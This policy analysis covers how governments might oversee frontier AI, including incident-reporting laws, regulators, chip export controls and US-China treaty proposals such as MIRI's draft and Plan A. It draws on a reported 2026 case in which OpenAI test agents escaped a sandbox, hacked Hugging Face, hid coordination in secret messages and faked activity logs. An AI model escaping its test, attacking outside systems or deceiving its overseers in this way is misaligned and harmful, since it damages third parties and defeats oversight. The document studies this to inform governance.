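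The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and from the governments concerned.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| **May** | OpenAI detects irregular activity by its agents |
| **10–13 July** | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| **16 July** | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident |
| **17 July** | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data is affected |
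| **19 July** | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems |
| **20 July** | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were involved in the hack |
| **21 July** | OpenAI tells the public |
| **10 August** | A California official says the hack was below the state's reporting threshold |
| **24 August** | The EU sends AI companies its first formal requests for information |
| **29 September** | California serves OpenAI with a subpoena |
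| **16 November** | California sues OpenAI |

Hugging Face, the victim, discovered the attack and stopped it. It also reported the incident to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI said in its first statement that its own security team had discovered the activity internally, but Hugging Face had already gone public by the time of the 19 July alert. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed the hacking only after the FBI had heard about it, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). Two days after OpenAI's announcement, The National (2026) could not establish whether anyone had told the White House or the federal cybersecurity agencies. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities.

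The authorities could have known about a serious hack for at least four days without knowing that an American company's AI had carried it out. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute as saying that if a foreign state had done the same thing, "we would likely call this a dangerous act of cyber-espionage". If the victim had been a Chinese company, the Chinese government might have spent those days blaming the US government, which could not have explained what had happened.

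Most of what outsiders have learned since then depended on OpenAI's consent. METR sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, to work at OpenAI for six days in total (METR, 2026). The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and that they agreed not to investigate how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. According to The Decoder, METR has since said that independent investigators need, among other things, to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents.

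California has tried to compel answers from OpenAI. The state alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general, and no court has ruled on the dispute. Four months after the Hugging Face hack, the state was still asking for a full list of incidents.

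### Knowing what developers are building

To prevent a disaster, a government needs to know about a model before its developer sells it. AI companies are likely to use the most capable systems internally first, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Officials therefore need regular reports on internal models, access to test them, and prompt notice when something goes wrong.

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define such incidents the same way. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why the Hugging Face hack may not have counted as one. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as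 an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happened outside a test designed to elicit it and showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

KQED reads the law as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena disagree, because OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, not deception. They thought the third condition would be the hardest to meet, and in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. On 26 August, METR reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, but a California official had already told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Under the law, a developer has to report an incident only after establishing that it was deceptive and dangerous,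 even though the point of a report is to help officials find that out.

Even when a developer must report an incident, the state learns little about it. The statute, as published by Counsel Stack, requires the reporting form to cover the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The largest developers must also send the state confidential summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use. The law lets them choose how to assess that risk, according to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

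Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in areas such as hacking, or expose a security failure, even if no one has been harmed. During an emergency, a company could send a brief notice first and the details later. Arnold and Llerena also want officials to share this information, because some state laws now restrict sharing what companies disclose about their internal models. California's emergency office replied to critics that SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Limiting paperwork is reasonable, but a company losing control of its agents is not a routine incident.

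The EU has much stronger powers on paper. Until August 2026 its officials could see a model only if the developer agreed. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, reports that Anthropic declined an invitation in the spring to discuss Mythos with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Since 2 August the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluations and access to models. It can also interview staff, and it has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers (Fortune, 2026). The office's first requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026).

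The relevant duties under the EU's AI Act begin when a developer puts a model on the market, and the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face hack was never on the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out this gap while covering a separate case, in which OpenAI's agents took over a German website. OpenAI reported that case, but outside researchers had found it first. The EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked other organisations. It is unclear whether the act covers models that escape during testing, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

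China's 2023 rules on generative AI have a similar limit, since they exempt companies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the Chinese public. Separate rules in force since November 2025 require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. Chinese officials might therefore hear about a hack sooner than California's would, but they would not necessarily hear about the model behind it.

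Britain relies on AI companies to cooperate. Its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had already evaluated the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the incident, when OpenAI announced the hack. The institute had good information about what such models could do, but no legal power to demand information it lacked.

### Judging what the reports mean

A report is useful only if somebody in government can understand it. The United States set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), where "super intelligence" means all AI. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported the resignation on the day OpenAI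 disclosed the hack. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) described the centre as tiny, with no permanent leader, and said it had stopped publishing its research.

Its independence is also in doubt. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, to report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Closeness to the president means a warning can quickly reach somebody with the authority to act. But the White House wants the United States to win the race, and may not welcome a finding that the leading American model is unsafe. A bill that a House committee advanced in June would write the centre into law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure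 advanced by House Science* (2026).

The European AI Office had 140 staff in the spring, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Its evaluation unit has 36 people (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), about one for each company that received the August requests. The Commission is adding 38 people to the office, while Anthropic alone is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security.

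Britain's institute is the best equipped of the Western bodies. In 2025 it had about £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public supercomputers. Congress had set aside up to $10 million for the American counterpart in 2024. But most frontier developers are based outside Britain, so the British government has the most expertise but less authority over them than the US government does.

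China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, began work in February 2025 as a network of existing universities and institutes, largely to represent China in international discussions. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, oversees the testing of public chatbots. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers were to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and breaches of business ethics. China therefore has a working system for checking models before release, but it built that system mainly to control what models say, and checking whether a model would sabotage its developer takes different skills.

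Agencies need compute as well as staff. About 1,200 agents found the secret message board in the OpenAI incident, and some 700 joined the attack. An agency with only enough compute to run a few agents at a time might test the same model for weeks without seeing how it behaves in large groups.

### Binding developers

Information about a dangerous model helps only if the government can act on it. The table compares the main rules with three proposals in Congress, as described in Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

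| Rule | What developers must do | What the government can do |
|---|---|---|
| **California's SB 53** | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | Seek fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| **New York's RAISE Act** | Much the same from 2027, but report within 72 hours | Seek fines |
| **EU AI Act** | Assess and reduce serious risks; report incidents | Fine up to 3% of global turnover; restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
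| **China's 2023 rules** | Pass a security assessment and register before launching most public chatbots | Refuse registration or suspend a service |
| **FRONTIER Act (proposed)** | Undergo evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Block dangerous models |
| **MONITOR Act (proposed)** | Get approval before releasing an advanced model | Block dangerous models |
| **SAFE AI Act (draft)** | Admit government evaluators; accept liability for models' unintended actions | Block dangerous models; require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

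All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months, which is how long the whole race to superhuman science lasts in the scenario behind Gan's model.

California nearly had a stricter law, SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, believes it would have covered the OpenAI incident. The ability to shut the model down would have been little use while OpenAI did not know its agents were loose. Audits might have helped more, because the company had noticed irregular activity in May and an auditor could have asked how it was responding. Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and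 might create a false sense of security. That objection does not fit this case, because the research model was about as large as OpenAI's flagship.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and now wants California to toughen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Anthropic has also changed its position. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says Anthropic supported disclosure laws while the risks were hard to define, but that it is now time for a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration. Outside experts would test large models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the others. The government could then block a release. The Hugging Face hack shows a weakness in this proposal, because there was no release to block. Amodei's November principles also cover training and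 internal use.

Existing law still gives governments some means of acting. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on the state's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, not on SB 53. It asks a judge to make the company change its conduct and give up profits from risky practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). An order to change its conduct would matter far more than the penalties the state also wants, which are $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the 80-odd losses of control as one violation, the penalties would total about $200,000, and investors reportedly value OpenAI at about $1.4 trillion.

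The EU's fines are large enough for companies to notice. A fine of 3 per cent would be $300 million for a company with an annual turnover of $10 billion. But officials must first prove a breach, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute how far the act applies in the agent cases. A company could also withdraw a model from Europe and keep developing it in California.

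China can probably stop a company more quickly than any Western government can, because developers there need government approval to launch a public chatbot and have little chance of defeating the government in court. Having this power does not mean the government would be willing to use it to slow down a national champion.

### Protecting model weights and controlling chips

Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run the model without paying to develop it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that AI companies can soon defend themselves against a determined state, so governments may need to help by sharing intelligence, vetting staff and testing defences. Amodei's proposal would require strong security and regular test attacks, and would have companies work with the government against the most capable attackers.

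Officials cannot help with a theft they have not heard about. In early 2023 a hacker broke into an online forum where OpenAI staff discussed the company's technology. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public, because the hacker had taken no customer data and did not seem to work for a government, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*. Aschenbrenner, then at OpenAI, was among those who worried that China could do the same. California's SB 53 would not necessarily bring the next case to light, because it requires developers to report stolen model weights only if somebody is hurt. It would not require a report if a foreign state copied a frontier model and used it for research.

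The Chinese government has fewer model weights to protect, since many leading Chinese developers publish theirs. It would need to start guarding weights if it joined an agreement to keep dangerous models out of circulation.

Enforcing export controls takes a different kind of capacity, closer to customs work. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, enforces the limits on AI chips along with controls on many other goods. Its budget was about $191 million in 2024, and Congress has since raised it. The Justice Department announced in December 2025 that one network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, some with false labels.

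A 2025 paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If most were comparable to Nvidia's H100, that would be more computing power than Huawei's Horinger site has now. The wide range reflects how little anyone outside the smuggling networks knows about the trade. Many of the chips went through Southeast Asia. For years, the bureau had only one export control officer covering both that region and Australasia.

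One proposal is to check chips' locations remotely by timing their replies to messages from a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 2 milliseconds, enough time for a 400-kilometre round trip, is at most 200 kilometres away. If an owner claims to keep a chip near Singapore, a server there could test the claim. A reply from Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 38 milliseconds. This would let a small agency check many chips without visiting them, although a bad connection can also cause a slow reply.

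Location checks would not stop a Chinese company from renting chips that stay in Malaysia. To control renting, officials have to know who uses foreign data centres as customers, including the owners behind shell companies. The United States also depends on other governments. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government decides whether to license the export of many of those machines.

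### Responding to an emergency

During the July incident, Hugging Face contained the attack and OpenAI ended the tests, disabled the message board and rebuilt the affected systems. Governments played no visible part. The companies were able to handle the incident because the agents were pursuing a narrow goal and Hugging Face noticed them. If the agents had been better at hiding, or had attacked several organisations at once, somebody would have had to coordinate the response and perhaps order a reluctant developer to switch off its systems.

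Speed is the main difficulty. The attack took the agents hours, according to Bloomberg's sources, while a human hacker would have needed weeks. A 15-day reporting deadline is far too slow for such an attack, and even New York's 72-hour deadline would often be too slow. The emergency function therefore needs people on duty at all times who know whom to call at each company and can reach someone with authority to act. Hugging Face has improved its alerts so that a serious warning reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

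The American government showed that it can act quickly against a product when it made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 in June. But the export-control powers it used are better suited to stopping a public release than a test inside an American company. The government could also ask a court for an injunction or try to use emergency legislation, but it would be working out its authority during the emergency.

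The European Commission has clearer authority. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, "EU threatens AI providers with model recall"). A recall removes a product from the European market, but it would not switch off an agent running on servers in Texas, so in this kind of emergency the EU and the UK would still depend on the US government and the company.

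After the July incident, American authorities mostly investigated. California opened a formal inquiry, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, mentions reports of a widening federal consumer-protection probe. Fifteen states jointly demanded information. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's announcement of the demand says OpenAI had "released" an experimental model, but the model escaped from a test and OpenAI never released it. The error matters because the AI Act's duties depend on this distinction.

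Washington's broader response was the White House Accord, which *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes as telling the companies to police themselves.

### A state-run AGI project

A government could also build AGI itself, but this would be the most demanding option because it would need the ability to do the research as well as everything described so far. The wartime Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak and had little competition for its physicists, whereas an AGI project would have to recruit from companies that can offer shares worth millions. The US government recently could not keep a director at its small testing centre for more than three months. It would probably have to take over existing companies, or contract with them and put officials in charge.

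The argument for having the government develop AGI itself is that this would reduce the usual difficulties of governing it. Officials would know what was being built because the government would be building it. The armed forces could guard the weights, and a president could order a pause without worrying that an American company would catch up. Involuntary defection from a treaty would also be less likely. Aschenbrenner thinks no start-up can safely handle superintelligence and expects the US government to end up running the effort.

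The main objection is that a state project would speed up the race. China may be able to see OpenAI's work as business, but it would find it harder to see a secret military programme that way and could respond with its own. The Armstrong model gives a rough idea of the trade-off. Teams in the model choose a safety level of μ/(ne), where n is the number of teams and e is their enmity, so safety falls as either rises. When μ is 1, four teams with an enmity of 0.5 choose a safety level of 0.5. If they merge into two national projects and enmity doubles to 1, the safety level is still 0.5. Nationalisation therefore makes the race safer in this model only if enmity grows by a smaller factor than the number of teams shrinks. The formula leaves out the extra money a state might spend, which could speed up development further.

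A government that ran the project would also have to regulate itself. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and supervised its safety, and critics argued for years that promotion weakened supervision. Congress abolished it in 1974 and made a separate regulator responsible for safety. Separating these jobs would be harder for a secret AGI project, because the regulator's staff would need the same clearances and would answer to the same president. Secrecy could also stop outsiders from exposing incidents, as they did with the July hack. Hugging Face was free to publish what had happened to it, and METR could publish at least part of what it found at OpenAI.

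The government could get some of the benefits of a takeover without one by paying for secure data centres, placing its own evaluators inside companies and agreeing in advance on who can order a shutdown. These steps would leave several companies competing, but they would look less like a national bid for superintelligence than a takeover would, and officials would learn to supervise the work before anyone asked them to run it.

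## Agreements proposed between states

Governments that could control their own AI developers would still have to decide what to promise each other. Proposals for an agreement between the United States and China range from a telephone line to a shared laboratory. The table lists them in order of how much they would require of a state. The order is rough because a limit on training compute could be mild or, as in MIRI's draft treaty, stricter than a pause.

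| Proposal | What states promise | Who runs it | Who has to join | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hotline and shared definitions** | To warn each other of serious incidents | Named officials on each side | The US and China | Distrust, but no penalty |
| **Exchange of safety research** | To share findings on how AI systems fail | Scientists and national institutes | Any willing country | The other side stops sharing |
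| **Common red lines** | Never to use AI for certain acts | Each government | The US and China first | Protest or retaliation |
| **Licensing** | To license only developers that meet a common standard | An international body and national regulators | Countries with developers or large markets | Loss of trade |
| **Knowledge for restraint** | The follower gives up the most dangerous work and the leader shares discoveries | The states themselves | The leader and any serious follower | The race resumes |
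| **Limit on training compute** | To train nothing above a set size | A council and a technical agency | Nearly every country | Sanctions, then force |
| **Verified pause** | To stop at an agreed level of capability | National regulators, open to each other's audits | The US, China and the chip-making countries | Destruction of new chips |
| **Joint project** | To build frontier AI together | A council of members | The US and China, if it is to end the race | Loss of access, perhaps sabotage |

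### Warnings, red lines and shared research

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If they had broken into a Chinese company instead, a hotline would have let American officials quickly explain that no government had ordered the attack. The call would help only if both sides agreed on what counts as an incident, and even California's law did not clearly cover the Hugging Face hack.

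*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's draft treaty and suggests stages that could lead up to it. The two governments would first promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, financial systems, hospitals or elections. Later they would exchange confidential annual reports on what their most consequential systems can do and what hardware runs them, and notify each other before large training runs. Neither side would reveal model weights or algorithms.

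The industry analyst Paul Triolo has proposed a crisis mechanism with red lines on cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft and use by third parties. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues that even this is more than the next phase of talks can deliver. Such red lines are also hard to enforce, because a country whose power grid fails may not know who attacked it.

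Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* predicts that a process lasting at least one to two years will produce a layered arrangement instead of a single arms-control treaty. One reason is that neither country has an institution ready to do its part. In China, eight bodies have a stake, from the internet regulator to the army, but none has clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier AI.

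Scientists can start cooperating sooner than governments. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* points to the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where leading researchers from both countries already discuss extreme risks. Governments could build on these meetings, starting with cooperation on safety methods that do not also make models more capable.

### Licensing to a common standard

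In 2023 the political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify countries rather than companies. Each country would license its own developers to a common standard, and members would refuse imports that relied on AI from a country without a certificate. Aviation has a similar system. The US Federal Aviation Administration can stop a country's airlines from adding flights to the United States if that country's regulator falls short of international safety standards.

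A trade penalty would hurt Singapore much more than the United States or China, because most countries need access to the American and Chinese markets. Licensing would slow the race only if the standard limited the speed of development.

### Knowledge in return for restraint

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, ask when a leader could persuade a follower to stop racing by sharing what it knows. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power while they forgo nuclear weapons.

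In one model, two states choose in every period whether to do AI research. Research may produce a useful discovery, and it may cause an accident that hurts both states. Any discovery by the more advanced state might be transformative AI, which ends the race. The winner then benefits in every later period, and the loser is harmed.

Under the bargain, the follower stops its research. Whenever the leader discovers something, it gives the follower one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps transformative AI for itself. If the leader stops sharing or the follower starts researching again, both race from then on.

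The follower therefore agrees to lose the race, and in return it gets technology that the leader has already tested, without paying for the research. The expected number of accidents halves because only one state is experimenting.

In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, the bargain works only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the lead is one, the follower would rather try to overtake, and if it is three or more, the leader has too little to fear and keeps everything. They call this the Goldilocks effect. It appears when the stakes of winning are high and ordinary AI advances are valuable enough that a follower would race however far behind it was. A large lead is enough to prevent a race if ordinary advances are worth less than this, but no lead is large enough if they are worth too much.

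Sharing knowledge would work better than paying money. A follower that took a single payment could keep racing. If the leader paid in instalments, it would stop paying once the follower could no longer catch up, and the follower would expect this. Shared knowledge keeps the follower close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its word.

The gap between public American and Chinese AI models is about three months, but nobody knows whether that equals one discovery or ten in the theoretical model. In that model, as in Fudenberg and Koh's, the follower cannot sabotage or attack the leader.

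The nuclear precedent is also disputed. Stafford and Trager note that about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have, but *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* describes a robust debate over whether the system built around the International Atomic Energy Agency has done more harm than good. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The overlap between peaceful and dangerous uses is a worse problem for AI, because many of the discoveries that improve an office assistant would also help a developer build AGI.

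### MIRI's draft treaty

Members of MIRI's proposed coalition would promise not to build superintelligence, which the draft treaty defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody knows how much training would produce such a system, the treaty would limit the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

| Operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| **Below 10²²** | No approval needed |
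| **10²² to 10²⁴** | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve, and developers may use only listed methods |
| **Above 10²⁴** | Banned |
| **More than 10²³ in further training of an existing model** | Banned |

The ban would start slightly below the amount of computation used to train models near the frontier in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

So that the limits could be enforced, owners would have 120 days to move any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into declared and monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. On the same assumptions, a site with the capacity of Huawei's Horinger data centre could reach the banned level of 10²⁴ in about three and a half hours. The coalition would track new chips from the factory onwards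 and could limit how many chips its members made.

The draft also restricts research into better training methods, more efficient AI chips, and ways to spread training across many sites. This is probably its most intrusive part, but a compute limit would not stay effective for long without it. Historically, the computation needed to reach a given capability has fallen by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a little over four years after the treaty began, a developer at the limit could build a system that would have taken 100 times as much computation at the start. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

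An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the coalition, and either country could veto decisions by the coalition's technical agency. If the United States suspected a secret project in China, it could demand an explanation within five days and ask for an inspection. The council would have to approve the inspection unanimously, so China could block it.

As a last resort, the draft avoids the veto by letting any member with credible evidence of a violation act alone, starting with sanctions if there is time and going as far as cyber sabotage or military strikes on data centres. The other members promise not to retaliate. Between the two great powers, enforcement would therefore depend on much the same threat as MAIM, though with a clearer red line and better information. China might still retaliate for an American air strike despite its promise.

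Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until researchers can make superintelligence safe, which may take decades. They also warn that a delay in signing their treaty would make it harder to enforce. In 2025 it was not obvious that existing models could do much AI research, so limiting the training of new ones looked sufficient. METR's finding about how much AI now speeds up Anthropic's progress suggests that a treaty signed today would also have to control what existing models work on, which would require more invasive checks.

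### Plan A

MIRI would stop AI well short of human experts, whereas the AI Futures Project would continue development under joint control. Its Plan A, published in July 2026 as *AI 2040*, is a scenario that recommends a course of action rather than predicting one. In the scenario, the United States and China make an agreement in 2029, a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. They pause development in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts, and restart it in 2040. Co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that he wanted the change to take perhaps a decade instead of one year.

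Each country would regulate its own companies, and firms such as Anthropic and Alibaba would still build and sell AI. Both countries would put nearly all their chips in data centres that the other could audit, publish how their developers train frontier models, and raise a shared limit on AI capability. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* supports the publication rule because publishing training methods could help people identify and stop dangerous practices.

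In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, worries that chips would keep accumulating during an ordinary pause. If the agreement then collapsed, the new race could have 10 or even 100 times as much compute as the old one. Plan A would therefore make new data centres easy to destroy. Each country could hold a kill switch for the other's new data centres, or build its own near the rival, with American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada.

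This partly addresses Gan's finding that growing compute shortens the time to respond to a breakout. But a kill switch works only on chips that the rival has found. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, reports the team's estimate that the two countries could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. A secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That is one reason for ending the pause. Another is that treaties collapse. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026.

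Plan A gives much less detail on how the two governments would settle disagreements. In the scenario, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 with AI that learns on the job. American regulators want to ban the method and Chinese regulators do not, so the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until both agree to a ban. A critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, argues that states would want a better procedure before letting a rival cripple their economies. One member of the Plan A team replies that the team considered adding more structure, would welcome a better design, and thinks even this arrangement would improve on the status quo. MIRI's draft sets a default for such disputes, keeping a new training method off the approved list if either the United States or China objects.

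The authors put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 per cent. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo sees a roughly 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe.

### Building it together

CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, is a common model for a joint AGI project. Each member state has a vote on its council and pays according to its national income. CERN's founding convention excludes military work and requires it to make its results available. Such an AGI project could hardly meet either condition, since its results would have obvious military uses and publishing them would let others build the same system.

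*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes an international organisation that would control most frontier compute. At first it would make decisions like the European Coal and Steel Community, which put French and West German heavy industry under a common authority after the Second World War. The proposal also extends MAIM.

*Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) proposes that mid-sized economies, in Europe and elsewhere, pool their computing power and researchers to build competitive frontier models. This would make them less dependent on the United States and China, but it would also add a competitor, which makes a race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

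Even a project that included everyone would solve only the racing problem. Scher and colleagues object that nobody knows how to align superintelligence, and an international body would not know either. They think a jointly monitored project might follow a halt, once alignment research has a record of success.

### Countries that stay out

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States stopped, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. A treaty between the two would therefore need to cover other countries before long.

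MIRI's draft would normally deny AI chips and chip-making equipment to any country outside the coalition. Such a country could still rent monitored chips in member states, unless members stopped that too. If it tried to build superintelligence, it would face sanctions and eventually force. Access to chips is the main incentive to join. The coalition could credibly threaten to withhold them because few companies can make advanced chips, but this would not stop researchers from moving abroad and looking for methods that need less compute.

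Any treaty on AGI development would need to cover Taiwan's chip-makers, but China would not accept Taiwan as an equal party. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangements. It is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts international inspections under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA.

Astral Codex Ten says that including other countries in the agreement isn't strictly necessary because none of them can do much with AI. The *Blueprint* suggests otherwise, since it expects mid-sized economies to have enough combined computing power to build frontier models within a few years. But they would still need a steady supply of chips, which the United States and China would control under Plan A.

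### Open weights and military use

Nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. MIRI's draft is therefore meant only to prevent large modifications to such models. Sixteen H100s could reach its limit of 10²³ operations in about ten weeks, so a small group could secretly retrain a powerful open model without owning enough chips to attract monitoring. If a developer wanted to publish a new model trained just under the main limit, inspectors would have to consider what others might add to it later.

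Plan A would ban new advanced open-weight models. One of its authors told the critic that the plan would still work without the ban. That claim is hard to reconcile with the plan's pause in 2035, when safety would depend mainly on keeping expert-level AI inside heavily guarded data centres. Open weights also weaken Stafford and Trager's bargain, because a leader cannot threaten to withhold a model the follower has already downloaded.

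MIRI's limits on training apply to armies as well as companies. Armed forces could keep using existing models, and sensitive sites could have more automated monitoring and fewer foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues think this exception would make the treaty easier for governments to accept, but admit that other members might consider it unfair. The exception would also make military bases attractive places to cheat.

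Military use poses a different problem for Stafford and Trager's bargain. The discoveries that the leader shares could improve the follower's drones or cyberattacks, so a government might refuse to share the discoveries that would make the bargain worthwhile.

### Concentrated power and lost benefits

Tracking chips and researchers would give governments new means of control over their citizens. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, but think the present course is worse. They expect that if a company built a superintelligence it could control, between one and ten people might end up in charge of the most powerful technology in history.

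The critique of Plan A is that it would cap AI services that keep no record of users' requests at 100,000 H100s' worth of compute worldwide, while allowing up to 100 billion H100s' worth for services without that privacy protection, at a time when most of the economy would run on AI. The reply says the plan could work with a much larger private share, and that having more companies and countries at the frontier would make abuse harder. But while Plan A gives each government a way to punish the other for racing, it provides no comparable way to stop either from spying on its own people.

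A treaty could also delay cures and economic growth. MIRI's draft keeps current models in use and makes exceptions for activities such as medicine and self-driving cars, but it acknowledges that the world would forgo other benefits. Plan A would give up much less. In its scenario, the economy grows by about 85 per cent a year in the early 2030s, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs, while a public dividend supports everyone else. Plan A answers the objection only if AI at the level of human experts is as productive as it forecasts.

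### The American lead

Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead as a drawback of their treaty, but accept it because they consider even a 10 per cent risk of extinction intolerable. Kokotajlo adds that the threat to democracy, which Katzke and Futerman also describe, gives Americans a domestic reason to want a deal.

Astral Codex Ten expects China to agree because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. The critic doubts China will see it that way, since it already leads in batteries, industrial robots and electricity generation. The Plan A author concedes that this would weaken the case for China's agreement, but says the United States would then have more reason to want a deal. Both sides have to want the agreement at the same time, a difficulty similar to the one in Stafford and Trager's model.

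The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research organisation, argues that China favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat while the rule of law makes American companies comply. This objection is stronger against research bans than against limits on training, because a few people could secretly break a research ban, while greatly exceeding a training limit would require a large number of hidden chips.

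In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman doubts that either government could carry out Plan A even if it wanted to. The plan assumes that the American government can direct its industry the way China's does. It also assumes that China will be as open to auditors as America. Outside evaluators could give officials the expertise they lack, but not the legal authority to act on it.

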